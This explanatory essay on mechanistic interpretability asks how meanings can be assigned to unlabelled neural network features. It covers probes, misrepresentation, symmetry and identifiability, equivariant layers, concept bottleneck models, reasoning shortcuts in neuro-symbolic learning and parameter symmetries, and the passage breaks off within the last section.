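# Identifying What Neural Network Features Mean When No Designer Specified Them

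## What would it mean for a feature inside a neural network to have a meaning?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. People choose the form of the arithmetic and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. Nobody specifies what the numbers computed in the middle of the chain should stand for. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

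Some of those middle numbers still rise and fall with recognisable things. In the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected language-processing networks one unit at a time found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of the current line. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies such internals, has since moved to much larger networks. A programmer can say what each variable in an ordinary program stands for, but a researcher studying a trained network has to propose meanings after the fact, and it is not obvious what would make a proposal true.

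### Layers, activations and directions

Most networks compute in layers of units, also called neurons. A typical unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A layer of 1,000 units therefore produces a vector of 1,000 activations, which one can picture as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Different inputs generally produce different points.

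A feature is a candidate unit of representation inside the network. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. Suppose one neuron is strongly active whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise, and turning it up or down shifts the output towards or away from blue things. It would be reasonable to call this neuron the "blue" feature. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated.

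So researchers also look at directions. A direction φ is a fixed weighting of all the units in a layer, and the strength of an activation vector h along it is the weighted sum φᵀh. If a layer of two units produces the activations (3, 4), its strength along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Along the direction (0.8, −0.6) it is 0. Both strengths depend on both units, so neither unit's activation alone determines them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studied Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, using a separately trained model called a sparse autoencoder to find directions. It compared a sample of these directions with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of them, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

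The word "feature" also refers to other objects, including the nodes of circuits, which are the parts of a network that jointly produce some behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this loose usage to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis".

### Vehicle and content

A worse ambiguity is whether "feature" refers to something inside the network or something in its input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two of the field's best-known papers. One describes features as "connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but also describes neurons as "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which puts features in the photographs.

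Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. The printed lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this distinction splits one research question into two. The first is which contents a language model represents at all, for instance whether it has any state for the age of the person typing. The second is which vehicles carry a given content, for instance whether a single neuron or a direction encodes the language of the input. "Feature" is best kept for the vehicle, and the remaining problem is to explain what content a feature has and what ties that content to it.

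### What correlation leaves out

The cheapest evidence is correlation. A researcher can train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations, for example whether a word is a noun or a verb. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, spells out what a successful probe establishes. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that h carries about Z is the difference:

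I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the information about Z is in the activations. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and an expected loss of 0.1 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about Z.

Information in this sense is everywhere, though. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note that a person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are. They also describe cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The activity of such a cell correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and elements of texture, so correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the cell represents.

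Correlation alone also cannot explain mistakes. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for a cup on their right, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as before. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined information so that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing were only carrying information of this kind, misrepresentation would be impossible.

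Explanations of behaviour also require that internal states can misrepresent. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The explanation makes sense only if some internal state can have the content "verb" while the word is a noun. Harding therefore proposes three criteria: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third criterion, on the ground that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and so doesn't help diagnose whether a state represents. This disagreement is about the criteria for identifying representations, and the waltzes explanation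 still requires a state whose content can be false.

It is hard to identify a state that can be wrong, because any apparent error can be removed by redefining the state's content to include it. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that the face-selective area of the brain responds to an outlet just as it responds to a face. Its activity then correlates perfectly with "face or face-like object", and if that is its content, it is never wrong. Its response to the outlet is an error only if its content is "face". The reason to favour "face" is that the relevant task is recognising other people, a fact that the correlation alone does not establish.

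Adding causal evidence does not remove the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that receives two pairs of objects and must report whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two answers. Suppose the network follows this algorithm except on one pair of unlike objects, where its internal state is the one it ordinarily has for like objects, and its output is wrong. If the natural algorithm is used to describe the network, that state misrepresents the pair as the same. But a second algorithm, which adds a built-in exception for that pair, describes the network perfectly and involves no misrepresentation. Calling the state an error therefore requires preferring the description that fits less well. One possible reason to prefer it is that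 the simpler algorithm predicts better elsewhere. Another is that the larger system treats the output as a mistake and tends to correct it.

### Three senses of "intended meaning"

Each of these cases turns on a standard, something the state is supposed to mean. Three different things can supply it.

The most familiar way for a feature to have a meaning is for a designer to assign it one. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose a list of concepts before training and make the network predict through units that correspond to them. If the unit for "wing" is highly active on a photograph of a fish, the unit is wrong, because its designer said in advance what it was for.

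An interpreter's label is a hypothesis made after the network has learned the feature. A researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature most, sees Russian wolfhounds and writes down "borzoi detector". Barez and colleagues warn that such labels reflect human choices, which may be subjective. A mismatch between the label and the feature's behavior is evidence against the label rather than a fault in the network. For example, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a "coffee" feature that turned out to activate on coffins, and the sensible conclusion was that the name did not fit.

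The remaining sense is a function acquired in training, which resembles what biologists mean when they say that a heart is for pumping blood. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines a system's task function as a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. If training preserved some state because its information about parts of speech helped reduce the network's errors, then on this view the state has a function, which it can perform badly. Applying this idea to current language models takes some care because, as Harding notes, they go through several stages of training with different objectives, and it is unclear whether what a model picks up from its prompt counts as the relevant kind of learning.

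A feature that no designer specified has no assigned meaning. People did choose the training objective, but it sets a standard for the network's outputs and doesn't determine what a particular direction in a middle layer means. An interpreter can still propose a meaning, but the hypothesis can't make itself true. Of the three, only the feature's acquired function could make an interpreter's label right or wrong independently of anyone's opinion. Philosophers of representation disagree about whether that function is definite enough to do so.

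### Three points on a line

The relations among features may also constrain what the features mean, even without a designer or a history. Perhaps only one assignment of meanings respects all the relations. A toy case shows when this is true.

An observer knows the distances between three unlabelled dots on a line. The observer must attach the labels "0", "1" and "3", which name positions on a ruler, so that the distances between the dots match those on the ruler. There are six ways to assign the labels. A second version of the task uses the labels "0", "1" and "2", with dots spaced to match.

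| Dot | Distances to the other two, positions 0, 1, 3 | Distances to the other two, positions 0, 1, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One end | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Middle | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Other end | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |

When the dots are at 0, 1 and 3, each has a different pair of distances to the other two, so only one of the six labellings works. If the dots are instead at 0, 1 and 2, the two end dots have the same pair of distances, so their labels can be swapped and two labellings work.

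The problem comes from the reflection that sends each position x to 2 − x. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some stated property unchanged. This reflection is a symmetry with respect to distance because the distances between dots are invariant, meaning that they stay the same when the dots are reflected. The midpoint between two dots is equivariant, meaning that it changes in a known way that matches the transformation. For example, the reflection moves dots at 0 and 1 to 2 and 1, and their midpoint moves from 0.5 to 1.5, which is where the reflection sends 0.5.

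Reflection can put the dots at 0, 1 and 2 back on the same three positions, with the labels at the two ends swapped. It also preserves the distances among 0, 1 and 3, but it cannot put those dots back on the same positions. A relabelling that preserves every relation in a structure is called an automorphism. The set 0, 1, 2 has two automorphisms, the swap and the trivial one that changes nothing. These form a group, meaning that combining or undoing them always gives one of the two. The set 0, 1, 3 has only the trivial automorphism. If at least one labelling fits a structure, the number that fit equals the number of automorphisms.

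An object's orbit is the set of all versions of it that a group's transformations can produce. Here, the two acceptable labellings form one orbit. An answer is identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, allows only that answer, or only that answer up to a stated symmetry. The labelling of 0, 1, 3 is uniquely identifiable, while the labelling of 0, 1, 2 is identifiable only up to reflection.

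More distance measurements cannot determine which end dot is 0 and which is 2. That requires an anchor, such as someone who saw the ruler telling us that one end dot is 0, in which case the other must be 2. An anchor on the middle dot would not help, because the distances already determine its label.

In a neural network, features take the place of the dots, properties of the world take the place of the labels, and the distances become whatever relations a researcher can measure, such as the angles between directions or how often two features are active together. How much of a feature's meaning do these relations fix, and what must fix the rest? The dot example suggests that symmetry is only part of the difficulty. Even the arrangement 0, 1, 3 has a unique labelling only because the observer knew that the labels were positions on this ruler. Noon, one o'clock and three o'clock have the same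 pattern of intervals and would fit the dots just as well.

### Whether there are separate features to interpret

A neural network's activity does not come already divided into features, and the features that current methods extract are not the only way to divide it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A method that looks for more than six directions may return nine, one for each combination such as "red circle", and miss the six that the model actually combines. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that in many cases the units that influence behaviour are products of two vectors, one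 for a role and one for whatever fills it.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network. They would judge each division by how well it supports prediction and intervention, much as biologists study cells for some purposes and organs for others. If they are right, a claim about what a feature means is always relative to a particular division of the network.

The DeepMind essay distinguishes the claim that many features are directions, which has considerable evidence behind it, from the claim that all or nearly all of them are, which is speculative. The successes of the weaker claim do little to support the stronger one. The essay uses Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation to describe what the stronger claim might leave out. A chess-playing network could obey the rule for moving knights because many small computations jointly produce legal moves,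 with no state that stands for the rule. The network would then have the knowledge, but a search for the feature that means "knights move like this" would find nothing.

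## Do symmetry constraints fix the meaning of features when a designer specifies the structure?

Designers can choose a symmetry group before training and build the network so that its features must respect it. If symmetry alone could determine what a feature means, it should do so in these networks, where the designers already know the group.

### What an equivariant layer fixes

Let G be a group of transformations, such as the rotations of an image, and write g·x for the input x after the transformation g. A layer f is equivariant if

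f(g·x) = ρ(g) f(x)

for every g in G and every input x. Here ρ(g) is the change in the activations that corresponds to g. The designer chooses the group, its effect on inputs and its effect ρ on activations. If ρ(g) leaves the activations alone for every g, the layer is invariant.

Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, use the eight rotations and reflections of a square image as an example. A network that recognises teapots should give the same answer for all eight versions of a photograph. It could discard orientation as early as possible, or it could let its hidden features turn with the picture and make only the final output invariant. The latter works because an invariant function F applied after an equivariant layer H is itself invariant:

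F(H(g·x)) = F(g·H(x)) = F(H(x))

It also keeps the orientation available for other tasks.

The most familiar equivariant layer is a convolution, which applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the input. Suppose a row of six pixels is joined end to end, so that a value shifted off the right end reappears on the left. A row containing a bright bar, (0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0), becomes (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0) when the bar moves one place to the right. Two different filters respond to these rows as follows.

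| Filter | Response to the bar | Response to the shifted bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next pixel minus this one | (0, 5, 0, −5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0) |
| Next pixel plus this one | (0, 5, 10, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 10, 5, 0) |

In both rows the response moves one place to the right, just as the bar did. To see why, write the response at position i as a weighted sum of nearby pixels:

yᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ

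Shifting the input by one position moves the old pixel xᵢ₋₁ to position i. The new response there is Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ₋₁, which equals the old response yᵢ₋₁ for any weights wₖ.

An unrestricted linear layer from six pixels to six units has 36 weights. Shift equivariance makes each unit use its neighbour's weights, shifted by one pixel, so training sets only six weights. Any values of those six satisfy the symmetry. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels responds to edges, and one that adds them responds to brightness, so requiring shift equivariance does not determine which of these features the layer learns.

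The constraint is still useful to an interpreter. If one unit responds to the left edge of a bar at its position, its neighbour responds to the left edge one place along, so a label that a researcher has checked at one position applies at all the others. The researcher has to establish that first label by other means, because the symmetry does not determine it.

Choosing the group also requires already knowing what the categories mean. *Alignment from equivariance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of satellite photographs that all have the same scale. Scaling is a symmetry of images, but it does not preserve the category "truck", so a network that treated large and small versions of an object alike might confuse a real truck with a toy truck on someone's lawn.

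### Splitting the group into parts

A designer can impose a stronger constraint by dividing the symmetry group into smaller groups. Higgins and colleagues describe three tables, each holding one cube and one pyramid, all different. Someone can rearrange the cubes without moving the pyramids, or the reverse, and the order of the two rearrangements doesn't affect the result. The full group is therefore a product of two smaller groups, one for the cubes and one for the pyramids.

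A representation is disentangled with respect to such a decomposition if it divides into subspaces, one for each smaller group, and each group changes only its own subspace. Here, rearranging the cubes would change one set of activations and rearranging the pyramids would change another. The designer can then say that a particular subspace represents the arrangement of the cubes, which comes much closer to specifying meaning than a convolution does.

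Whether a representation is disentangled depends on how the group is decomposed, though, and a group may have several decompositions. Movements in a plane split into horizontal and vertical ones, but they split equally well along the two diagonals. Suppose one unit tracks horizontal position and another tracks vertical. Each unit is a feature under the horizontal and vertical split. Under the diagonal split, moving along either diagonal changes both units, and the features are two directions that each combine both units.

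Even when the decomposition is fixed, symmetry can leave some freedom inside a subspace. For example, a pair of activations might move around a circle in step with an object's hue. Equivariance requires a sixth of a turn in hue to produce a sixth of a turn on the circle, but it doesn't determine which point on the circle represents red, so finding that point requires one known example.

### Moral principles as equivariances

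*Alignment from equivariance* proposes extending the idea from geometry to ethics. In one example, a question to a language model concerns a person who has embezzled money. Changing the person's name in the question should at most change the name in the answer, and if the answer is simply to report the person to the police, it should not change at all. This turns a moral principle into a concrete test of whether swapping the name in the question gives the same result as swapping it in the original answer.

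One attraction of symmetry constraints is that they can reduce the training data a network needs. The essay cites work on images in which an equivariant network needed about a tenth as much, and its author doubts that training on human feedback can cover every moral and legal rule without a similar saving. Geometric symmetries are easy to build into an architecture, but the author says that the corresponding mechanism for a moral principle is "not obvious to me". The author suggests starting with a toy language model that produces two-word sentences and trying to make one thumbs-down rating generalise to more cases than usual.

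A working mechanism would leave the same gap as the convolution did, because a model that gave everyone the same terrible advice, whatever their name, would pass the test. Moral symmetries are also harder to specify than image symmetries. A program can shift pixels without knowing what the picture shows, but deciding which changes leave a moral situation the same already takes moral judgement. The author is unsure even about names, since one could argue that the questions to ask after a random assault should depend on who the victim is.

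### Making the user part of the symmetry

The symmetries so far relate inputs, activations and outputs. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also consider the human user, and define a model as interpretable for that user if it satisfies four symmetries.

The central constraint, inference equivariance, compares two routes from an input to a prediction. The user can let the model predict and then translate the result into their own terms, or they can translate the input first and predict with their own mental model. If the two routes agree for every input, the user can predict what the model will do. But checking every input is infeasible, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions.

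Information invariance requires a compressed version Z of the input X that keeps everything relevant to the output Y, so that I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) even though Z has much less entropy than X. The user can then ignore X and check only the step from Z to Y.

Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where each set determines the other. Under concept-closure invariance, a translation is sound if the new words pick out the same objects. For example, translating "black" into the French "noir" is sound, but translating it into "un" is not.

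Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Suppose a model's output is likely to be 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot reproduce this behaviour, because no weighted sum is high when either input is on alone and low when neither or both are on. A researcher who can also reason about functions with a kink in them can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

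Inference equivariance starts from a fixed translation map between the model's terms and the user's, and the properties of the user's mental models are also "assumed to be given". Concept closure can be used to distinguish a good translation from a bad one only if someone already knows which objects each word applies to. For a feature that nobody designed, the researcher is still looking for the translation.

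Barbiero and colleagues answer three objections, though none is quite this one. One of the three is that interpretability depends so much on the user and the task that no universal definition is possible. They reply that three of the four symmetries refer explicitly to a human, so the definition can be universal in form and still vary by user. This is fair, but it confirms that the user's concepts are an input to the theory.

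Another objection is that symmetries may not capture everything people mean by interpretability, particularly loose notions such as simplicity. Barbiero and colleagues respond that researchers can extend the framework by analysing a new property either as a consequence of the existing symmetries or as a reason to refine them. They also address the worry that the mathematics will put people off, noting that each symmetry has an intuitive example.

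The list of symmetries has already changed. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) derives three symmetries from premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited computing power, and leaves open whether there are others. The new symmetry for concepts compares changes in scores, so if enlarging an apple raises the user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's. How much the score rises is a matter of convention, like the choice between inches and centimetres. This condition is only loosely a symmetry, because transformations that always raise a score cannot form a group. A group must include a transformation that does nothing and the inverse of every transformation, and neither of these raises the score.

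### Concept bottleneck models

The concept bottleneck model applies these ideas most directly. Its designers choose the concepts before training. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and another part predicts the output from the concepts alone. A person who notices a wrong concept prediction can correct it and see how the output changes.

Barbiero and colleagues say that such models satisfy concept closure by construction, because they must use concepts from the user's vocabulary. *The Standard Interpretable Model* is more cautious. According to its survey of existing methods, no architecture guarantees that a concept keeps its meaning, and concept bottleneck models only encourage this through a training penalty for disagreeing with human labels. The more cautious description is better, because the architecture guarantees that the output depends on a unit called "wing",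 but only the labelled examples connect that unit to wings.

The labels also have to be good. Many developers now save effort by asking a pretrained model to label the concepts. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues tested whether three models that process both images and text could rank copies of a handwritten digit, colored in increasingly intense red, by redness. The models mostly disagreed with one another and with the true order. For two of them, the answer could depend on which image came first.

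One of these two, Moondream2, turned out to have the information it needed. The researchers made a set of reference images, sorted them by redness and matched each test image to its nearest reference in the model's activations. This ranked the test images perfectly, with no further training. The model had lacked a reliable way to read "red" off those activations, and the reference images supplied one because people had put them in order.

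A fixed concept list can also worsen a model's predictions. The same team trained small language models with 623 concepts on a corpus based on simple children's stories. The pure bottleneck model had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a second channel that bypassed the concepts closed most of the gap, and the concepts still matched their labels. But when nothing restrained the extra channel, much of the computation moved into it, and changing a concept affected the next word only about a third as much, on average, as in the pure bottleneck model.

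### Reasoning shortcuts

Labelling every concept in every training example is expensive, so designers sometimes supply rules instead. In one common kind of neuro-symbolic system, a neural network called the concept extractor turns a raw input into values for named concepts, and a reasoning layer applies explicit logical rules to those values to produce the output. The training examples are labelled only with the correct output. Designers hope that only the intended concepts will make the rules give correct outputs.

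*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car to explain why this fails. The car's concepts include "pedestrian" and "red light", and it must stop if and only if at least one is present. A second rule lets an ambulance on an emergency call drive through red lights but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
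| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Stop |

A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still stops exactly when it should under the ordinary rule. A network whose "red light" concept responds to both also stops correctly. Both have learned reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong assignments of concepts that still satisfy every rule and give correct outputs. Reasoning shortcuts do harm when someone relies on the concepts. If asked why it stopped for a pedestrian, the car would report a red light. Under the emergency rule, it would not stop for the pedestrian.

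More data under the ordinary rule would not help, because the wrong networks act correctly in every possible scene. Marconato and colleagues generalize this. If the rules give the same output for different concept values, and the extractor is flexible enough to learn any mapping, training on outputs cannot identify the right extractor, even with unlimited, noiseless data.

Three of the four scenes lead to "stop" under the ordinary rule. For each of them, the extractor can report any of the three concept combinations that lead to "stop", so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments give perfect behaviour, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If training uses both rules, and whether there is an emergency is always known, no other scene has the same pattern of actions as "red light only". Only the two scenes with a pedestrian remain interchangeable, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 assignments. All four identify the pedestrian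 correctly. The three that are shortcuts get only the red light wrong, and only when a pedestrian is also there, which doesn't change the correct action under either rule.

The extractor's structure also affects how many shortcuts remain. Suppose a system reads two binary digits and must report whether they differ. If the extractor handles the pair as a whole, 16 assignments of digits satisfy the rule, and the 15 unintended ones are shortcuts. If it must process each digit separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. This shortcut comes from a symmetry of the rule, because flipping both digits never changes whether they differ.

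### Counting the mappings that fit

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the question as a constraint problem with a definite answer. The designer provides a set of network outputs, a set of concept labels, some rules and an intended mapping from outputs to labels. If the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies the rules, there are no reasoning shortcuts.

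Take four outputs, n₀ to n₃, and the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, each of which must go to exactly one output. There are 24 ways to assign them. The designer intends each output to have its own number as its label, but provides only two rules:

φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3

φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3

The only pairs that add up to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to n₀ and n₃, and each pair can go in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid mappings. The intended mapping, with labels listed in order from n₀ to n₃, is (0, 1, 2, 3). The other seven are shortcuts, such as (0, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 0, 1).

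Labelled examples can resolve the remaining ambiguity. If n₀ is labelled 0, then n₃ must be 3, and only two mappings remain. Learning the label of n₁ then identifies the correct one. A single label can't guarantee that we identify the mapping, because it has only four possible values and there are eight candidates.

A different problem has three outputs and the labels 0, 1 and 2. The rules require each output's label to be one more than the previous output's, with 0 following 2. Three mappings satisfy them, (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), so knowing the label of any one output is enough to determine the mapping.

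The number of known labels needed to fix the mapping depends on which labels the symmetries leave unchanged. In each problem, the valid mappings form a single orbit, because a relabelling that respects the rules can turn any of them into any other. In the clock problem, these relabellings are rotations. Every nontrivial rotation moves all three labels, so one known label is enough to rule them all out. In the addition problem, swapping 1 and 2 leaves 0 and 3 unchanged, so knowing that n₀ is 0 doesn't rule out the swap. The midpoint of the dots 0, 1 and 2 was a useless anchor for the same reason.

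### Why ruling out swaps is not enough

The most obvious kind of shortcut is mixing up two concepts, so a designer might check only whether swapping two labels in a valid mapping ever gives another valid mapping. Every shortcut-free set of rules passes this check, because its only valid mapping is the intended one.

The clock problem also passes the check. Exchanging 0 and 1 in (0, 1, 2) gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks the rule that the second label should be one more than the first, and every other exchange fails in a similar way. Two shortcuts still remain, because a rotation moves three labels at once, which no single exchange can do. So passing the check is necessary for uniqueness but not sufficient.

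Even a trivial automorphism group, one that contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, does not guarantee a unique mapping, as Takemura and colleagues note. For example, suppose the clock problem has one more rule, that φ(n₀) is not 2. This removes (2, 0, 1) and leaves (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). The only relabelling that turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0) is a rotation, but it also turns (1, 2, 0) into the forbidden (2, 0, 1), so it is not an automorphism. The automorphism group is now trivial, but two mappings are still valid.

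The rule that the number of labellings equals the number of automorphisms applies when two structures must match perfectly, as when every distance between the dots had to agree with the ruler. A designer's rules don't have to require a perfect match. They can exclude part of an orbit and leave an irregular remainder, and then the number of symmetries no longer gives the number of valid labellings.

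Looking at which outputs the rules connect doesn't help much either. The rules of the addition problem form two separate groups, while those of the clock problem link all three outputs in a chain, yet both problems have shortcuts. MNIST-Half, a benchmark that uses handwritten digits from 0 to 4, has separate groups of rules and no shortcuts, provided that every label goes to exactly one output. If labels can repeat, two shortcuts appear. One of them, (0, 1, 3, 2, 3), uses 3 twice and never uses 4. Finding a complete condition that guarantees uniqueness is still an open problem.

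### How hard it is to check, and what the benchmarks show

Without such a condition, a designer can search for shortcuts instead. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative mapping proves that the rules are ambiguous, and it can be checked quickly. But if NP ≠ coNP, as is widely conjectured, uniqueness does not always have a comparably short proof. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest set of additions that removes them is NP-hard, at least when each addition may fix several labels at once.

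These are worst cases. A modern solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. It counted the shortcuts twice, once with labels allowed to repeat and once with each label assigned to exactly one output, and stopped at 10,000 mappings.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if labels can repeat | Shortcuts if they cannot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-XOR (digits) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
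| MNIST-Half (digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (patterns) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The arithmetic tasks come close to determining their concepts, while the driving tasks leave theirs far from determined. The researchers encoded CLE4EVR and the two driving tasks from only four or eight hand-made examples each, so a complete training set could rule out more mappings. For Kandinsky they had to cut the concepts from 18 to 8, so its counts are a lower bound for the full problem. All of the counts cover mistakes the rules permit, not how often trained networks make them, although Marconato and colleagues cite many studies in which networks trained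 in the standard way learned shortcuts.

Takemura and colleagues then tried to repair the rules. Their greedy method finds a shortcut, picks an output where the shortcut differs from the intended mapping, fixes that output's label, and repeats. It removed every shortcut in six of the eight tasks. In BDD-OIA it had to fix all 21 labels, which amounts to specifying the whole mapping by hand. Fixing labels at random worked in 80% of runs on CLE4EVR, where the greedy method failed. Neither method succeeded on SDD-OIA within 100 rounds.

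### Known remedies

Fixing labels is the most direct remedy. The others that Marconato and colleagues review each change one of four things: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the range of mappings the network can learn, or the training objective. Training on several tasks at once strengthens the rules, as the emergency rule did for the car. Processing each object separately narrows the range of mappings, as it did for the binary digits. Matching inputs to a few labelled prototypes adds a little direct supervision.

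If no shortcut remains among the mappings that assign one definite set of concepts to each scene, then under some further assumptions a network that fits the outputs perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. One assumption is that spreading probability across concept values that lead to different outputs never makes the reasoning layer more certain of its output. Common systems based on probabilistic logic satisfy this assumption.

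Some methods try to expose the ambiguity rather than remove it. A car trained only on the ordinary rule could divide its confidence between "pedestrian" and "red light". Its decision to stop would be just as reliable, and people could see from its uncertainty that they shouldn't reuse those two concepts elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues conclude that no one has yet found an effective way to prevent shortcuts without substantial labelling.

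### What an ordinarily trained network lacks

Every result about shortcuts depends on a list of concepts, explicit rules that relate them, and a target mapping, all of which the designer wrote down. Takemura and colleagues' analysis excludes representations that a network learns end to end, without explicit symbolic rules.

A language model trained to predict the next word has none of the three. Its training objective has no rule relating one internal feature to another. Without a target mapping, nobody could tell which of the surviving interpretations were shortcuts, even with a list of them. Researchers can extract features afterwards, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, but *The Standard Interpretable Model* points out that someone must then match those features to human concepts. Each new version of the model may have different features, so the matching must be redone each time.

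*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues) contrasts interpretability with research on recovering hidden causes from data. That research usually assumes that true, human-interpretable variables produced the observations. Interpretability has no true concept labels to recover, so the evidence can at best narrow a feature's meaning to a class of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. In the addition problem, two questions reduced eight mappings to one only because the designer had supplied the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 and someone knew the answers.

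## Which differences inside a network make no difference to what it computes?

An ordinarily trained network has no designer-supplied rules, but it still has symmetries, because many different settings of its weights produce exactly the same outputs. A parameter symmetry is a transformation g of the weights θ that leaves the network's function f unchanged for every input x:

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x)

These transformations usually change the activations in the middle of the network, which are what a researcher inspects when deciding what a feature means.

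### Swapping, rescaling and mixing units

The simplest parameter symmetry swaps two hidden units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of 10 units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function the network computes.

Units that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. An input of 1.5 gives an activation of 3 and adds 9 to the output. Multiplying the incoming weight by 5 and dividing the outgoing weight by 5 changes them to 10 and 0.6. The same input then gives an activation of 15 and still adds 15 × 0.6 = 9. This works for every input because ReLU(5z) = 5 × ReLU(z), and it works for any positive factor. A negative factor would turn the unit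 on for inputs that used to leave it off.

Where one linear map feeds directly into another, the freedom is much larger. If W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and g is any invertible matrix, then

W₂W₁x = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x

Suppose two units between the maps have activations (3, 4), and the next unit weights them by (1, 2), which gives 3 + 8 = 11. If g replaces the activations with their components along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the activations become (5, 0), the outgoing weights become (2.2, −0.4), and the result is still 11.

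With a ReLU between the two maps, mixing the values can change the output. Without mixing, the ReLU turns (4, −3) into (4, 0), so the output is 4. Mixing first turns (4, −3) into (0, 5), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and the output becomes −0.4 × 5 = −2.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain linear parts of this kind. Their attention layers compare words by taking inner products of "query" and "key" vectors, so a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible linear change to the queries.

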